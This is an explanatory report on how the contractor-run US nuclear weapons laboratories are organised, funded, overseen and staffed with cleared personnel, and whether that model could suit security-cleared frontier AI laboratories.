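# Contractor-run national laboratories as a model for security-cleared AI laboratories

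## What is a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory?

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at three laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia, both in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. The federal government owns all three, but private organisations run them with their own employees, many of whom hold top-level security clearances. Such sites are usually called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, and its basic form is much the same today, though the operators have changed.

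The arrangement has lately attracted attention outside the nuclear world. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold secrets that foreign governments want to steal. The most valuable are probably the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, whereas a spy who copied a warhead design would still have to find plutonium and build a factory. Some people who worry about such theft cite the weapons laboratories as proof that private employers can do secret work on a large scale.

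Supporters of the model have a good case on scale. The eight government-owned sites that make up the nuclear weapons complex have about 59,000 contractor employees, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy (DOE), oversees the sites. But a large secret workforce may still leak, and AI researchers with offers from several rich companies may not accept terms that suit weapons physicists. Whether a frontier AI developer could run this way therefore depends on whether the arrangement protects secrets and whether it can attract the people and money that frontier AI needs.

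### GOCO, M&O contract and FFRDC

Three terms are common in discussions of the laboratories, and people often treat them as synonyms. All three apply to the weapons laboratories, which adds to the confusion.

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the government owns the facilities and a contractor employs the staff. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment at wartime Los Alamos, and the University of California supplied the employees and managers. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories now follow this model, while federal employees run the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

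A management and operating (M&O) contract puts an outside organisation, called the operator, in charge of the laboratory. Federal purchasing rules reserve these contracts for government-owned or government-controlled establishments that work mainly on an agency's major programmes, and DOE is their principal user. The operator may be a company, a university or a consortium formed for the purpose. Unlike an ordinary contractor, which delivers a product such as a truck or a study, the operator runs a whole institution for years. Broadly, the government sets the objectives and pays the costs, and the operator decides how to do the work.

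A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a federal agency sponsors over the long term to meet a need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The sponsor lets the center see government data, and other companies' confidential data, that an ordinary contractor would not normally get. In return, the center may not compete with private firms for federal contracts. This restriction matters little to a weapons laboratory, but it would be a serious problem for a frontier AI developer, which depends on selling its models to businesses, consumers and federal agencies.

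The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, a list current to 7 July 2026, marks sixteen contracts as both M&O and FFRDC, one for each of the sixteen GOCO national laboratories. Livermore is typical. The government's contract record, reproduced in *DEAC5207NA27344* on the contract-tracking website HigherGov, describes it as an FFRDC operating under an M&O contract. Eight other M&O contracts carry no FFRDC status. These include the contracts for the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles warheads, the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, and the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores crude oil and has no major secrets to protect. An M&O contract is thus a general way of running a government site, to which the government adds security.

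Some GOCO-like arrangements have no M&O contract. At Los Alamos, for example, a separate company cleans up old contamination under its own cleanup contract, alongside the laboratory's operator. Some FFRDCs are not GOCO sites. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, runs several for the federal government from its own offices. Anyone proposing to copy "the laboratory model" for AI could therefore mean the GOCO arrangement, the M&O contract, FFRDC status, or all three.

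### Who owns what, including the secrets

The government owns a weapons laboratory's land, buildings, supercomputers and plutonium. It also owns the records of the work, with exceptions such as personnel files. The operator provides a management team, a payroll and employment policies.

When Sandia last changed operator, thousands of scientists and engineers got a new employer but stayed where they were, which suggests how thin the private layer is. A Honeywell subsidiary, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS), won the contract in December 2016. A Lockheed Martin subsidiary had held it until then. NNSA's *Sandia National Laboratories* records that the handover ran from 18 January to 30 April 2017 and that NTESS's term began on 1 May.

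Only the employer is private at these laboratories, so they provide limited evidence about how private companies would handle secret work. A frontier AI developer also owns its model weights and code, and its investors expect a return on them. To copy the laboratory model in full, the government would have to acquire that property or build its own from scratch. If it copied only the employment arrangement, with privately employed staff holding clearances, the company would still own the weights and code that spies want.

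Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. This applies whether a federal employee or a contractor's employee wrote it down, and the government's position is that the law can cover even a private citizen's independent work. An operator cannot sell Restricted Data or keep it when its contract ends. Model weights have no such status in American law. They are ordinarily a company's trade secret, which the company may license or publish, as the makers of open-weight models do.

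To see weapons design information, a person needs a Q clearance, DOE's highest, which has requirements similar to those for the Top Secret clearance that other agencies use. It requires a federal background investigation. Under the need-to-know rule, the holder's work must also require the information, so a Sandia engineer with a Q clearance has no right to browse Livermore's warhead designs out of curiosity. A frontier AI developer, or a part of one, would be a cleared AI laboratory if it adopted similar rules, with clearances for its staff and classification for its key work.

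### Why the Army hired a university

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he chose to direct it, was willing to serve in uniform, but several of the physicists Oppenheimer most wanted to recruit were not. Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi in particular objected that scientists could not argue freely about physics inside a chain of command. Groves agreed to let the staff be civilians for the early stage of the work. He kept the option of putting them in uniform later but never used it.

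The scientists then needed a civilian employer, and in 1943 the University of California took on that role. Oppenheimer was on its faculty, and it had long experience running a large physics laboratory. The university traces that laboratory, now Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, to 1931 and has managed it for the government since 1943. Physicists on leave from other campuses were also used to working for a university.

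The Army needed scientists and technical staff quickly, on terms that the civil service could not easily offer, and a university could hire and buy supplies without drawing attention to the Army's purpose. According to NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts*, a short account of its contracting policy, the Corps of Engineers awarded the contracts to attract and keep the scientific and technical talent that the bomb required.

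The reason for using an outside employer was recruitment. Secrecy came at first from the Army's fences and mail censors, and later from statute and clearances. This history offers some support for the view that the model could suit AI, where talent is scarce and mobile, but less for the view that private employment was itself a security measure.

Congress kept the arrangement after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, to contract with private organisations to operate government-owned facilities.

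Sandia began as the division of Los Alamos that turned bomb designs into weapons that a military crew could store, handle and drop. The University of California thought this was industrial engineering, a poor fit for a campus, and wanted to give it up. In 1949 President Truman asked AT&T, then the country's dominant telephone company, to take over. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up a subsidiary called Sandia Corporation, which ran the laboratory for no fee. AT&T gave up the work in 1993, and Lockheed Martin and its predecessor company then owned Sandia Corporation until 2017. Livermore, the youngest of the three, opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory and a rival to Los Alamos, also under the university.

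Sandia National Laboratories also argues that working for a contractor largely insulates GOCO scientists from political pressure, and so frees them to give the government honest technical advice. The claim is plausible because an operator's employees are not federal employees. But Sandia is describing itself, and its operator depends on the government for the contract.

### The three laboratories in 2026

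According to GAO, the three laboratories are primarily responsible for nuclear weapons design and the related science and engineering. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia develops the nonnuclear components around it.

| Laboratory | Main work | Operator | Owners of the operator | Contract ends | Contract value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Nuclear weapons design; also nonproliferation, intelligence and counterterrorism research | Triad National Security | Battelle Memorial Institute, University of California, Texas A&M University | 31 October 2028 | Up to $25 billion over ten years (2018 award) |
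| Lawrence Livermore | Safety and reliability of the nuclear explosives package; high-energy-density physics and computing | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Bechtel, University of California, BWXT, Amentum | 30 September 2031, with an option to 2032 | About $26.2 billion over roughly six years (2024 estimate) |
| Sandia | Nonnuclear components and systems engineering for all US nuclear weapons | NTESS | Honeywell | 30 April 2027 | $2.6 billion a year (2016 award) |

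The values date from different years, and none is a yearly budget. GovCon Wire, a trade news site, reports the Los Alamos figure, which comes to $2.5 billion a year. Defense Daily's *No Protests Filed Against Sandia Lab Contract Award* reports the Sandia figure. The Livermore estimate, the most recent, comes from HigherGov's (2024) summary of NNSA's justification for extending the contract without competition, and works out at somewhat over $4 billion a year. Los Alamos and Sandia each employ well over ten thousand people, and Livermore has the smallest staff of the three, so the two older figures almost certainly understate what Los Alamos and Sandia cost now.

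A few organisations own or part-own several of the operators. On DOE's July list, Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation based in Ohio, runs seven of the sixteen laboratories, either alone or as part-owner of the operator. It is also a subcontractor at Livermore, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026). Honeywell has a part in running three of NNSA's eight sites. No frontier AI developer appears on DOE's list. Running a nuclear site is a specialised business, and a new entrant would be bidding against organisations with decades of experience.

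The parent company of a laboratory's operator can evidently reorganize while the laboratory remains federal property, as happened with Honeywell in 2026. In May, Sandia National Laboratories (2026) described its operator as a wholly owned subsidiary of Honeywell International, and an executive of Honeywell's aerospace business sat on the operator's board. In June, Honeywell spun that business off to its shareholders (Honeywell Aerospace, 2026), and the remaining company is now called Honeywell Technologies. DOE's July list still gave Honeywell International as the owner of Sandia's operator.

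Sandia's contract is the next to run out. NNSA (2022) exercised all five of its one-year options at once, extending the contract to 30 April 2027, and DOE's list shows no further option years. In its policy paper, written some time after September 2024, NNSA had not yet decided whether to extend the contract again or open it to competition. It said the decision would depend on whether competition promised a meaningful improvement in cost or performance. Its provisional schedule puts Sandia's next competition in fiscal year 2036, which implies an extension of around nine years. Any extension needs the approval of the Secretary of Energy.

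NNSA is spacing out its contract competitions because they take up a great deal of staff time and, when several run at once, bidders struggle to find enough managers who can do the work. Six of its eight contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027. The agency now aims to hold one competition every other year.

An extension of some length for Sandia's contract looks much likelier than a new operator in May 2027. The contract had less than ten months left at the date of DOE's July list, whereas NNSA allowed more than a year to recompete the Savannah River contract, issuing a draft solicitation in September 2024 for an award in 2026. DOE's list records no extension for Sandia, but that is weak evidence, because the list still gave Livermore's contract as ending in September 2026, long after NNSA had extended it to 2031.

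## How does the contract divide control, money and risk?

Sandia's next contract will probably look much like the present one, whoever wins it, because DOE assembles its management and operating contracts largely from standard clauses. Los Alamos, operated by Triad National Security, is the easiest example to use because NNSA has published the laboratory's fee figures in some detail.

### A year's money at Los Alamos

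Congress appropriates money for the weapons programmes each year. NNSA's programme offices then decide what they want from each site and issue work authorizations that describe the work and set its funding. Triad hires the scientists, runs the buildings and buys the goods and services it needs, from machine parts to construction.

All of NNSA's M&O contracts reimburse the contractor's costs, according to a 2025 GAO review. Under a fixed-price contract, by contrast, a contractor that underestimates its costs loses money. Agencies use cost reimbursement when they cannot define the work well enough to ask for a fixed price. Certifying a warhead without exploding it is very hard to price in advance, and the amount of work can change with each year's appropriation.

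The government pays only allowable costs, which are those the contract and federal cost rules let it reimburse. These include laboratory equipment and wages (up to a limit per person), but not alcohol or lobbying. Triad draws money straight from federal accounts instead of sending invoices and waiting for payment. Under this arrangement, called letter-of-credit financing, an operator needs little capital of its own to run a laboratory that spends billions. Officials are supposed to review the costs once a year.

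The operator's reward is a fee on top of its costs. NNSA's *Modification No. P00194* (2024), an amendment to the Los Alamos contract, lists the sums for each year. For fiscal 2021, the third year, NNSA estimated the cost of the work at $2.046 billion. Triad, the operator, could earn a fee of up to $46.5 million, of which about $20.5 million was fixed and about $26 million depended on its performance rating. It earned $43.2 million, losing about 13 percent of the performance-based part. That was 2.1 percent of the estimated cost, but actual spending was probably well above the estimate, which would make the true percentage lower.

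Triad did worse in its first year, when it earned only about two-thirds of the at-risk part of its fee and missed out on $7.7 million. A lower rating can therefore cut the fee substantially, but the sums are tiny compared with the cost of the laboratory.

NNSA rates the operator every year. Before the fiscal year starts, NNSA writes a plan with goals and criteria, such as the *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024) for the year that ended in September 2025. After the year ends, officials write a report, and a federal official sets the fee. The operator can comment but has no right to bargain. The results for fiscal 2025 come from NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), and the last column is the fee at risk multiplied by the percentage.

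| Goal | Award fee at risk | Rating | Share earned | Amount earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9.96 million | Very Good | 90% | $8.96 million |
| Global nuclear security | $2.85 million | Excellent | 93% | $2.65 million |
| Science and technology | $2.85 million | Excellent | 98% | $2.79 million |
| Safety, security and business operations | $4.27 million | Very Good | 85% | $3.63 million |
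| Construction and infrastructure | $4.27 million | Good | 75% | $3.20 million |
| Leadership | $4.27 million | Excellent | 93% | $3.97 million |
| Total | $28.46 million | Very Good | 89% | $25.20 million |

Some of these scores look generous. Triad carried out five of the ten large weapon experiments it had planned for the year at its main X-ray test facility and still earned 90 percent under the weapons goal, though it had also delivered a finished plutonium core for a warhead almost three months early. Many high-priority construction projects ran late and over budget. Triad lost about $1.1 million in fee as a result, while the government paid for the overruns. Triad was rated Excellent for leadership even though NNSA complained that it had been slow to tell the local federal staff about drone incursions and an impaired security officer.

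NNSA had rated Triad Excellent overall the year before, at 91 percent (Robbins 2024, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*). The drop to Very Good was two percentage points, worth somewhat under $600,000 on the 2025 pool.

Other operators score in the same narrow band. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* gives percentages for seven of NNSA's eight sites, all between 89 and 92 percent. NNSA's published figures show that Sandia's operator earned 86.7 percent in fiscal 2006, when it could earn at most $8.9 million. It seems more likely that officials who work with an operator every day are reluctant to give it a low mark than that all the operators are about equally good. The exception in 2025 was the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the operator earned about $13 million of a possible $32 million in incentives tied to defined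 milestones. One case proves little, but it suggests that operators lose more money for missing a milestone than for being criticized in a report.

### Who can give the operator orders

Only a contracting officer, a federal official with written authority to commit the government, can change the contract. A programme manager in Washington who wants something outside the authorized work has to go through that officer. NNSA headquarters tells the operator what to produce, while federal staff in a field office at each site manage the contract and oversee safety and security from day to day.

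The operator chooses its own staff, but NNSA approves its yearly pay increases and must approve or review more than 30 kinds of personnel action, according to GAO. It also chooses its own subcontractors, but needs the contracting officer's consent for the larger subcontracts.

Most of the detailed rules come from DOE orders, the department's internal directives on matters such as nuclear safety, security and property. An order binds the operator only once the contract lists it, and the contracting officer can revise the list during the contract. When DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives in August 2026, 34 of them were in the contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). Many of the others were presumably not in the contract because the lab does no weapons work.

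This would be a convenient route for setting up a cleared AI laboratory, because the government could write its security requirements into the contract and tighten them later without a new law each time. Operators accept such open-ended rules because the government reimburses the cost of following them. A company that paid for its own compliance would have much more reason to object.

### Inventions, data and accidents

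Operators generally own the patents on what their employees invent. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets nonprofit contractors take title to inventions they make with federal money, and DOE has given for-profit operators similar rights by waiver. The government keeps a free licence to use each invention. After paying the inventors their share and covering its patent costs, the operator has to put most of the remaining licence income into the laboratory's research, so owning the patents is not very lucrative.

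The government can, however, keep title to inventions from the weapons programmes, and the Atomic Energy Act bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

Data and software are mostly the government's too. It has unlimited rights in data first produced under the contract. With DOE's permission, the operator may claim copyright in software and license it commercially, but the government keeps its own licence. Model weights trained with contract money would probably count as data or software under these clauses. If so, an AI company that trained a model as the operator of a government laboratory could not withhold the weights from the government, as it generally can today.

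The government also carries most of the risk of accidents. Private firms are willing to handle plutonium because of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the act, DOE covers its contractors' liability to the public for a nuclear accident, even if the contractor was at fault, up to a ceiling of well over ten billion dollars. For ordinary accidents, the operator buys insurance, which is an allowable cost, and the government reimburses most claims above the policy. The operator's owners pay if its senior managers acted wilfully or in bad faith. DOE can also fine an operator for breaking nuclear safety or secrecy rules.

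In February 2014, for example, a waste drum that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent material burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, which took no new waste for about three years. NNSA withheld roughly 90 percent of the Los Alamos operator's fee for the year, or about $57 million. That was a severe penalty for the operator's owners, but the recovery cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars.

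No equivalent of Price-Anderson covers harm from an AI model. A 1958 law lets DOE and the military departments indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks, so the government could offer a cleared AI laboratory some protection. It would have to decide how much protection to offer without the decades of reactor experience that insurers and Congress can draw on for nuclear accidents.

### What the laboratory may not compete for

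Los Alamos is also an FFRDC, which limits the work it can seek. Under federal purchasing rules, the agreement between an FFRDC and its sponsor must bar the center from competing with non-FFRDC organizations when a federal agency requests proposals, unless the request is for operating an FFRDC. Under the same rules, the government does not intend an FFRDC to use privileged information or access to facilities to compete with the private sector. The center may work for customers other than its sponsor when private firms cannot supply what those customers need. In fiscal 2025, for example, Los Alamos worked with other agencies to modernise the ground systems of the network that detects nuclear explosions, according to NNSA.

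The prohibition does not apply to the parent organisation or its other subsidiaries in their non-FFRDC work. Honeywell can therefore bid for an ordinary Air Force contract, although the subsidiary that runs Sandia cannot bid for one on the lab's behalf.

The effect on a frontier AI developer would depend on where the government drew the boundary of the FFRDC. If the whole company became one, its commercial sales would be hard to reconcile with the rule on privileged access. If a subsidiary instead ran a separate government laboratory, the parent could keep selling its own models, but it would have to show that those products used nothing its employees had learned inside the laboratory. That would be difficult when the same people understood both the laboratory's work and the company's products.

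### When the operator changes

Los Alamos has changed operator twice this century. In 2006 the contract passed from the University of California to Los Alamos National Security, a consortium of the university, Bechtel and others. That contract lasted until 1 November 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Triad, which the university also partly owns, then took over.

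When a new operator takes over a laboratory, it normally has to offer jobs to nearly all the existing staff apart from the top managers. Most employees stay under a new employer, as happened at Sandia in 2017. They also keep their security clearances, because the government grants them. The owners' representatives and senior managers leave.

Pensions are more awkward. Until 2006 the staff belonged to the University of California's pension plan. When the laboratory changed operators that year, they could choose between a new pension modelled on the university's and a package built around a retirement savings account. Staff hired later got only the savings account. In 2018 Triad took over the pension plan that its predecessor had set up. The government reimburses an operator's pension contributions as an allowable cost, so the pensions ultimately depend on the federal budget. Without that backing,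 a bidder would have little reason to take on pension obligations to thousands of people it had never hired.

Competition for these contracts is fairly limited. GAO found in 2016 that about half of DOE's M&O spending the year before went to contracts awarded without competition or after a single offer. NNSA officials reply that their six competitions since 2015 drew between two and five proposals each. According to an internal NNSA review, each competition also takes up about two years of the operator's leadership time, one before the award and one after. Replacement is therefore a real threat to an operator's owners, but it is disruptive for the government to carry out and does little to change how the thousands of other employees work.

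### Too much supervision or too little?

In fiscal 2022, NNSA had about 1,800 federal employees and its operators had about 59,000, a ratio of one to thirty-three. Many of the 1,800 work on programmes at headquarters and never supervise a site directly. GAO reported in 2024 that the agency's planned budget requests through fiscal 2026 were still about 200 posts short of the number its own 2020 staffing study called for. According to Government Executive (2024), another internal review in 2020 found that programme offices lacked the resources to oversee contractors effectively on two weapon modernization programmes.

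The situation has probably worsened since. NNSA lost staff and froze most hiring in 2025, during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* reports that Marvin Adams, who ran the agency's weapons programmes until that January, worried that understaffing would delay warheads, while a spokesperson called the reductions "manageable".

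With so few people, NNSA has to rely on the operators to find and report their own failings, through what it calls a contractor assurance system. In its 2025 report on Los Alamos, NNSA found that Triad's efforts to improve this system had not consistently produced something NNSA could rely on. Its examples included how Triad analysed the causes of problems and how it closed them out. This is a serious weakness in the model because, although the government owns the site and writes the rules, much of what it knows about compliance comes from a company whose fee depends on what it reports.

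NNSA also has trouble finding out what its work costs. Its operators keep accounts in different ways, so neither the agency nor Congress can easily compare their costs or add up the cost of a programme that spans several sites. Congress required a common reporting system by December 2020. GAO has made 28 recommendations on the subject, and 17 were still open in July 2025.

The operators have the opposite complaint. In January 2022 NNSA set up a small team of its own officials, the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, to find out what was slowing the sites down. The team held about 250 interviews, mostly with current and former NNSA officials and operators' representatives, and published 18 recommendations that September. It described a culture in which people tried to eliminate risk instead of managing it. It also reported that successive reviews took a lot of time but seldom changed a plan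 much, and that staff spent too long answering requests for data. The team wanted headquarters to answer requests for approval by a deadline, and to treat a request as approved if nobody answered in time.

It also wanted to abolish the award fee, arguing that the fee did not motivate most of the workforce. This is plausible, since a physicist at Los Alamos gains little if Triad's owners earn 91 percent of the available fee instead of 89.

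The team interviewed people who work under the rules and would naturally complain about them, but at least 12 of its 18 recommendations closely resembled those of earlier outside reviews. NNSA did less than the team had asked. According to GAO, officials kept the award fee because federal limits on fixed fees would have left operators with less money, and so a weaker incentive. They also declined to loosen their controls on contractors' pay. They did lengthen contract terms. The new contract for the Pantex warhead plant has three five-year options instead of the usual five one-year options.

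At Livermore, NNSA tried to copy a simplified contract from SLAC, a civilian physics laboratory in California, but gave up because the two sites were too different. Officials instead listed more than 200 "pain points". Most came from old policies and guidance rather than the contract. The local federal office had written some of these, and the laboratory itself had written others. Some of what an operator calls federal micromanagement may therefore come from its own rules.

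By September 2024 NNSA counted 11 of the 15 resulting reforms as implemented, meaning that the team in charge had stopped taking significant action on them. GAO looked closely at six reforms and found that most lacked adequate goals or data to measure them against. NNSA had also disbanded the group that the reform teams reported to. NNSA accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, but on this evidence it could not tell whether the initiative had made the sites any faster.

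Both complaints can be true. Federal staff can spend their days approving individual subcontracts and personnel actions and still not know what a warhead programme costs across several sites. A shortage of staff may make this worse, since checking a form takes less expertise than judging the work. Adding federal employees would help only if some of them had the technical knowledge to challenge the laboratory's scientists, and such people are scarce.

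DOE has since moved towards lighter rules. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), DOE's announcement of 13 August, presents the revised directives as a way to give scientists more time to work while keeping "rigorous safety and security standards". It gives few details of the changes to individual directives. Berkeley Lab told its staff that updating its own policies and training to match would take weeks or months, so it is too early to judge the effect.

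The announcement cites GAO among the independent reviewers who had long criticised DOE's directives as needlessly complex. GAO is warier about how far DOE has relaxed supervision elsewhere. A month before the announcement, GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) described how DOE's Office of Science, which oversees most of the civilian laboratories, had given approval powers for 20 building and equipment projects to laboratory directors, who work for the operators. DOE and NNSA planned to judge the change by the existing yearly ratings of each operator, but GAO pointed out that those ratings cannot show whether the policy is working across the department.

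## How are staff cleared and secret work kept apart?

DOE has handed some building and equipment decisions to laboratory directors, but it still decides who may see classified information. An operator such as Triad can usually hire a scientist on its own authority, but a federal official must then decide whether to clear that scientist for classified work. In 2025, the wait was commonly five or six months.

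### From job offer to Q clearance

When a physicist accepts a weapons job at Livermore, the laboratory first has to check her citizenship. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), the order that governs clearances, allows only US citizens aged 18 or over to hold one. Permanent residents who are not citizens cannot apply. Dual citizens can, according to Sandia National Laboratories' staff guide *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest*, although a second citizenship can affect access to some of the most restricted weapons data.

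In rare cases, DOE gives a foreign citizen limited access to particular classified information. The person must have unusual skills that a project urgently needs, and there must be no qualified American available. Even then, the person may see only what the US government would be willing to release to their home country, so a Chinese or Russian researcher would get almost no access.

Livermore also needs a specific reason to request the clearance. The order forbids requests made only to build a pool of cleared employees or in anticipation of unspecified classified work. The rule limits cost and the number of people with access, but it would be awkward for an AI company that wanted its researchers cleared before it had classified work for them.

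The physicist then takes a drug test and gives her fingerprints. DOE treats marijuana as an illegal drug even where state law allows it, as in California and New Mexico. She also fills in a long federal questionnaire, the SF-86, about where she has lived, worked and studied, her finances, any arrests, her drug and alcohol use, and her foreign contacts. Federal personnel security staff check the form and send it to the investigators.

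The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, carries out most federal background investigations, and the FBI does some. For a Q clearance, investigators search criminal, credit and employment records, and interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours and co-workers. DCSA hires private companies to do some of this work, but the federal government decides whether to grant the clearance.

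A DOE official makes that decision by comparing the investigators' findings with government-wide guidelines. An unfavorable finding does not automatically disqualify an applicant. DOE's *Defense Nuclear Security* explains to applicants that bankruptcy is a legitimate way to deal with debt and that mental health treatment does not in itself disqualify them. Unpaid taxes and a roommate who uses illegal drugs are both security concerns. DOE refuses a clearance when it cannot resolve a serious concern.

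Clearance refusals are probably uncommon. The head of the Defense Department's hearings office said that 98 percent of the department's clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on security in private industry. The figure presumably leaves out people who gave up or never applied. DOE uses the same national guidelines, so its rate is unlikely to be very different.

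### The appeal

If DOE cannot resolve a concern about the physicist, it must follow a procedure called administrative review, which is set out in federal regulations (10 CFR Part 710). She receives a letter listing each concern and then has 20 calendar days to ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. She may see the relevant documents from her security file and bring a lawyer at her own expense. She must show why DOE should grant the clearance, and the government does not have to prove that she is a risk.

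Either she or DOE can appeal the judge's decision to a panel, whose decision is final. If she declines a hearing, the director of the personnel security office decides, and she can still appeal to the panel. After a final refusal, she must wait a year before asking DOE to reconsider, and she needs a genuine job offer that requires a clearance.

The same procedure protects people who already hold a clearance from losing it arbitrarily. Livermore has no vote at any stage, and DOE informs it of the result. This gives employees some protection from a vindictive manager, but it also means that an operator cannot keep a scientist on classified work if DOE objects.

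### What Q and L allow

DOE also grants a lower clearance, called L, after a lighter investigation. It differs from the Q clearance mainly in access to Restricted Data about nuclear weapons. A Q clearance makes a person eligible for Restricted Data at every level, including Top Secret, and for the largest quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the lowest level, Confidential, and smaller quantities of nuclear material.

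An L holder can still see other kinds of national security information up to Secret. An L-cleared technician at Sandia with a need to know could read a Secret military document but not a Secret drawing of a warhead component. Other agencies' ordinary clearances have a similar gap. A Defense Department Top Secret clearance does not give its holder a Q, although DOE will normally accept the existing investigation instead of ordering a new one.

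DOE terminates a clearance when the holder leaves the job or no longer needs access, and usually when the holder takes leave of 90 days or more. DOE could reapprove the physicist without a full new application if she returned to Livermore within two years, her last investigation was recent enough, and nothing troubling had come up since. After three years at a technology company, she would need to submit a full new application. This matters little to people who spend their careers at one laboratory, but AI researchers change employers often.

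### How long it takes

DOE's latest detailed figures on clearance times, which it presented to NISPPAC in March 2026, cover contractor employees in calendar 2025. They are averages for the fastest 90 percent of cases. For first-time cases at the Top Secret level, the level of investigation a Q clearance needs, the monthly averages included 187 and 153 days. For the Secret level, which corresponds to an L clearance, they ranged from roughly 93 to 110 days.

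Those figures are much better than during the backlog of the late 2010s. In early 2018, DOE contractors waited an average of 385 days for a Top Secret-level decision, including 344 days for the investigation, according to ClearanceJobs (2018), a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Secret Clearance Processing Times Hit Lowest Number This Year* (2022) reported that the total had fallen to 105 days by early 2022, so by 2025 waits had lengthened again, though not to the 2018 level.

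The table gives times in days for a first Top Secret clearance. The Defense Department row, which ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026, is for comparison.

| Who | Period | Cases counted | Application | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE contractors | Early 2018 | Fastest 90% | 17 | 344 | 24 | 385 |
| DOE | January to March 2022 | Fastest 90% | – | – | – | 105 |
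| DOE contractors | Two months in 2025 | Fastest 90% | – | – | – | 187 and 153 |
| Defense Department contractors | Reported September 2026 | All cases | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

The Defense Department's average includes its slowest cases, so it is not strictly comparable with the DOE rows. The Defense Department now takes longer to decide cases than to investigate them. DOE makes its own clearance decisions, so that backlog should not delay Livermore staff. In May 2025, DOE officials said the department had met or exceeded its targets for both investigations and decisions for two consecutive quarters (NISPPAC, 2025).

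DOE applicants have probably had a shorter wait in 2026. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) that by the end of March DCSA was finishing the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret-level investigations across the government in an average of 57 days. If the application and decision stages at DOE still took about as long as in 2018, the total would be around 100 days. That is a guess, because the decision stage could easily have slowed as investigators passed on more finished cases.

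### Waiting, and the number of people cleared

While she waits, the physicist works on the unclassified side of the laboratory, where she can take training, write general-purpose code, or do research that the laboratory intends to publish. She cannot attend a classified meeting, log in to a classified computer or, usually, walk unescorted into a building where people do classified work. DOE can grant temporary access in exceptional cases, when a delay would damage the mission. Her salary is an allowable cost throughout, so the government pays it.

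DOE had nearly 121,000 cleared people enrolled in continuous vetting, the automated checks that follow a clearance, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). That total covers the whole department, including nuclear cleanup sites and headquarters, with no separate counts for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia or for Q and L clearances.

DOE reported about 9,300 first-time decisions on contractors at the Top Secret level in 2025 and about 2,100 at the Secret level. If the whole cleared workforce had the same mix, around 100,000 people would hold a Q clearance. The true figure could be quite different, since people at the two levels may stay in their jobs for different lengths of time.

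The number of Q holders at the three weapons laboratories must be a good deal smaller. Together the laboratories employ roughly 40,000 people, some of whom work on open science or are still waiting for clearance. Most of the rest very likely hold a Q, which would mean tens of thousands of Q holders on the laboratories' own payrolls. Even the low end of that range would exceed the workforce of most frontier AI developers.

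### Checks after the clearance

Until recently, DOE ordered a new investigation of each Q holder about every five years. DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026). Continuous vetting has replaced them, which means government systems check cleared people against criminal, financial and other records and send an alert when something changes. An FBI service, for example, can report the arrest of anyone whose fingerprints it has on file. Cleared employees must also report certain events themselves, such as foreign travel.

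DOE had already changed its practice. Its representative told NISPPAC that DOE orders a reinvestigation only when it cannot resolve an alert or something the employee reported. DOE completed 307 Top Secret-level reinvestigations of contractors in the first three months of 2025 and 44 in the last three.

DOE should now learn of an arrest or sudden large debts within weeks or months instead of at the next five-year review. But the new system is better at detecting legal and money problems than disloyalty. A spy who pays the bills and stays out of jail may never trigger an alert, and investigators no longer interview the spy's colleagues on a regular schedule. It is hard to judge how much the loss of those interviews matters, since they did not reliably catch spies either.

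Alerts also create work. In September 2026 representatives of defence contractors complained that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new projects, and DCSA officials said they had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. These reports are about Defense Department contractors, but DOE also uses DCSA's vetting service.

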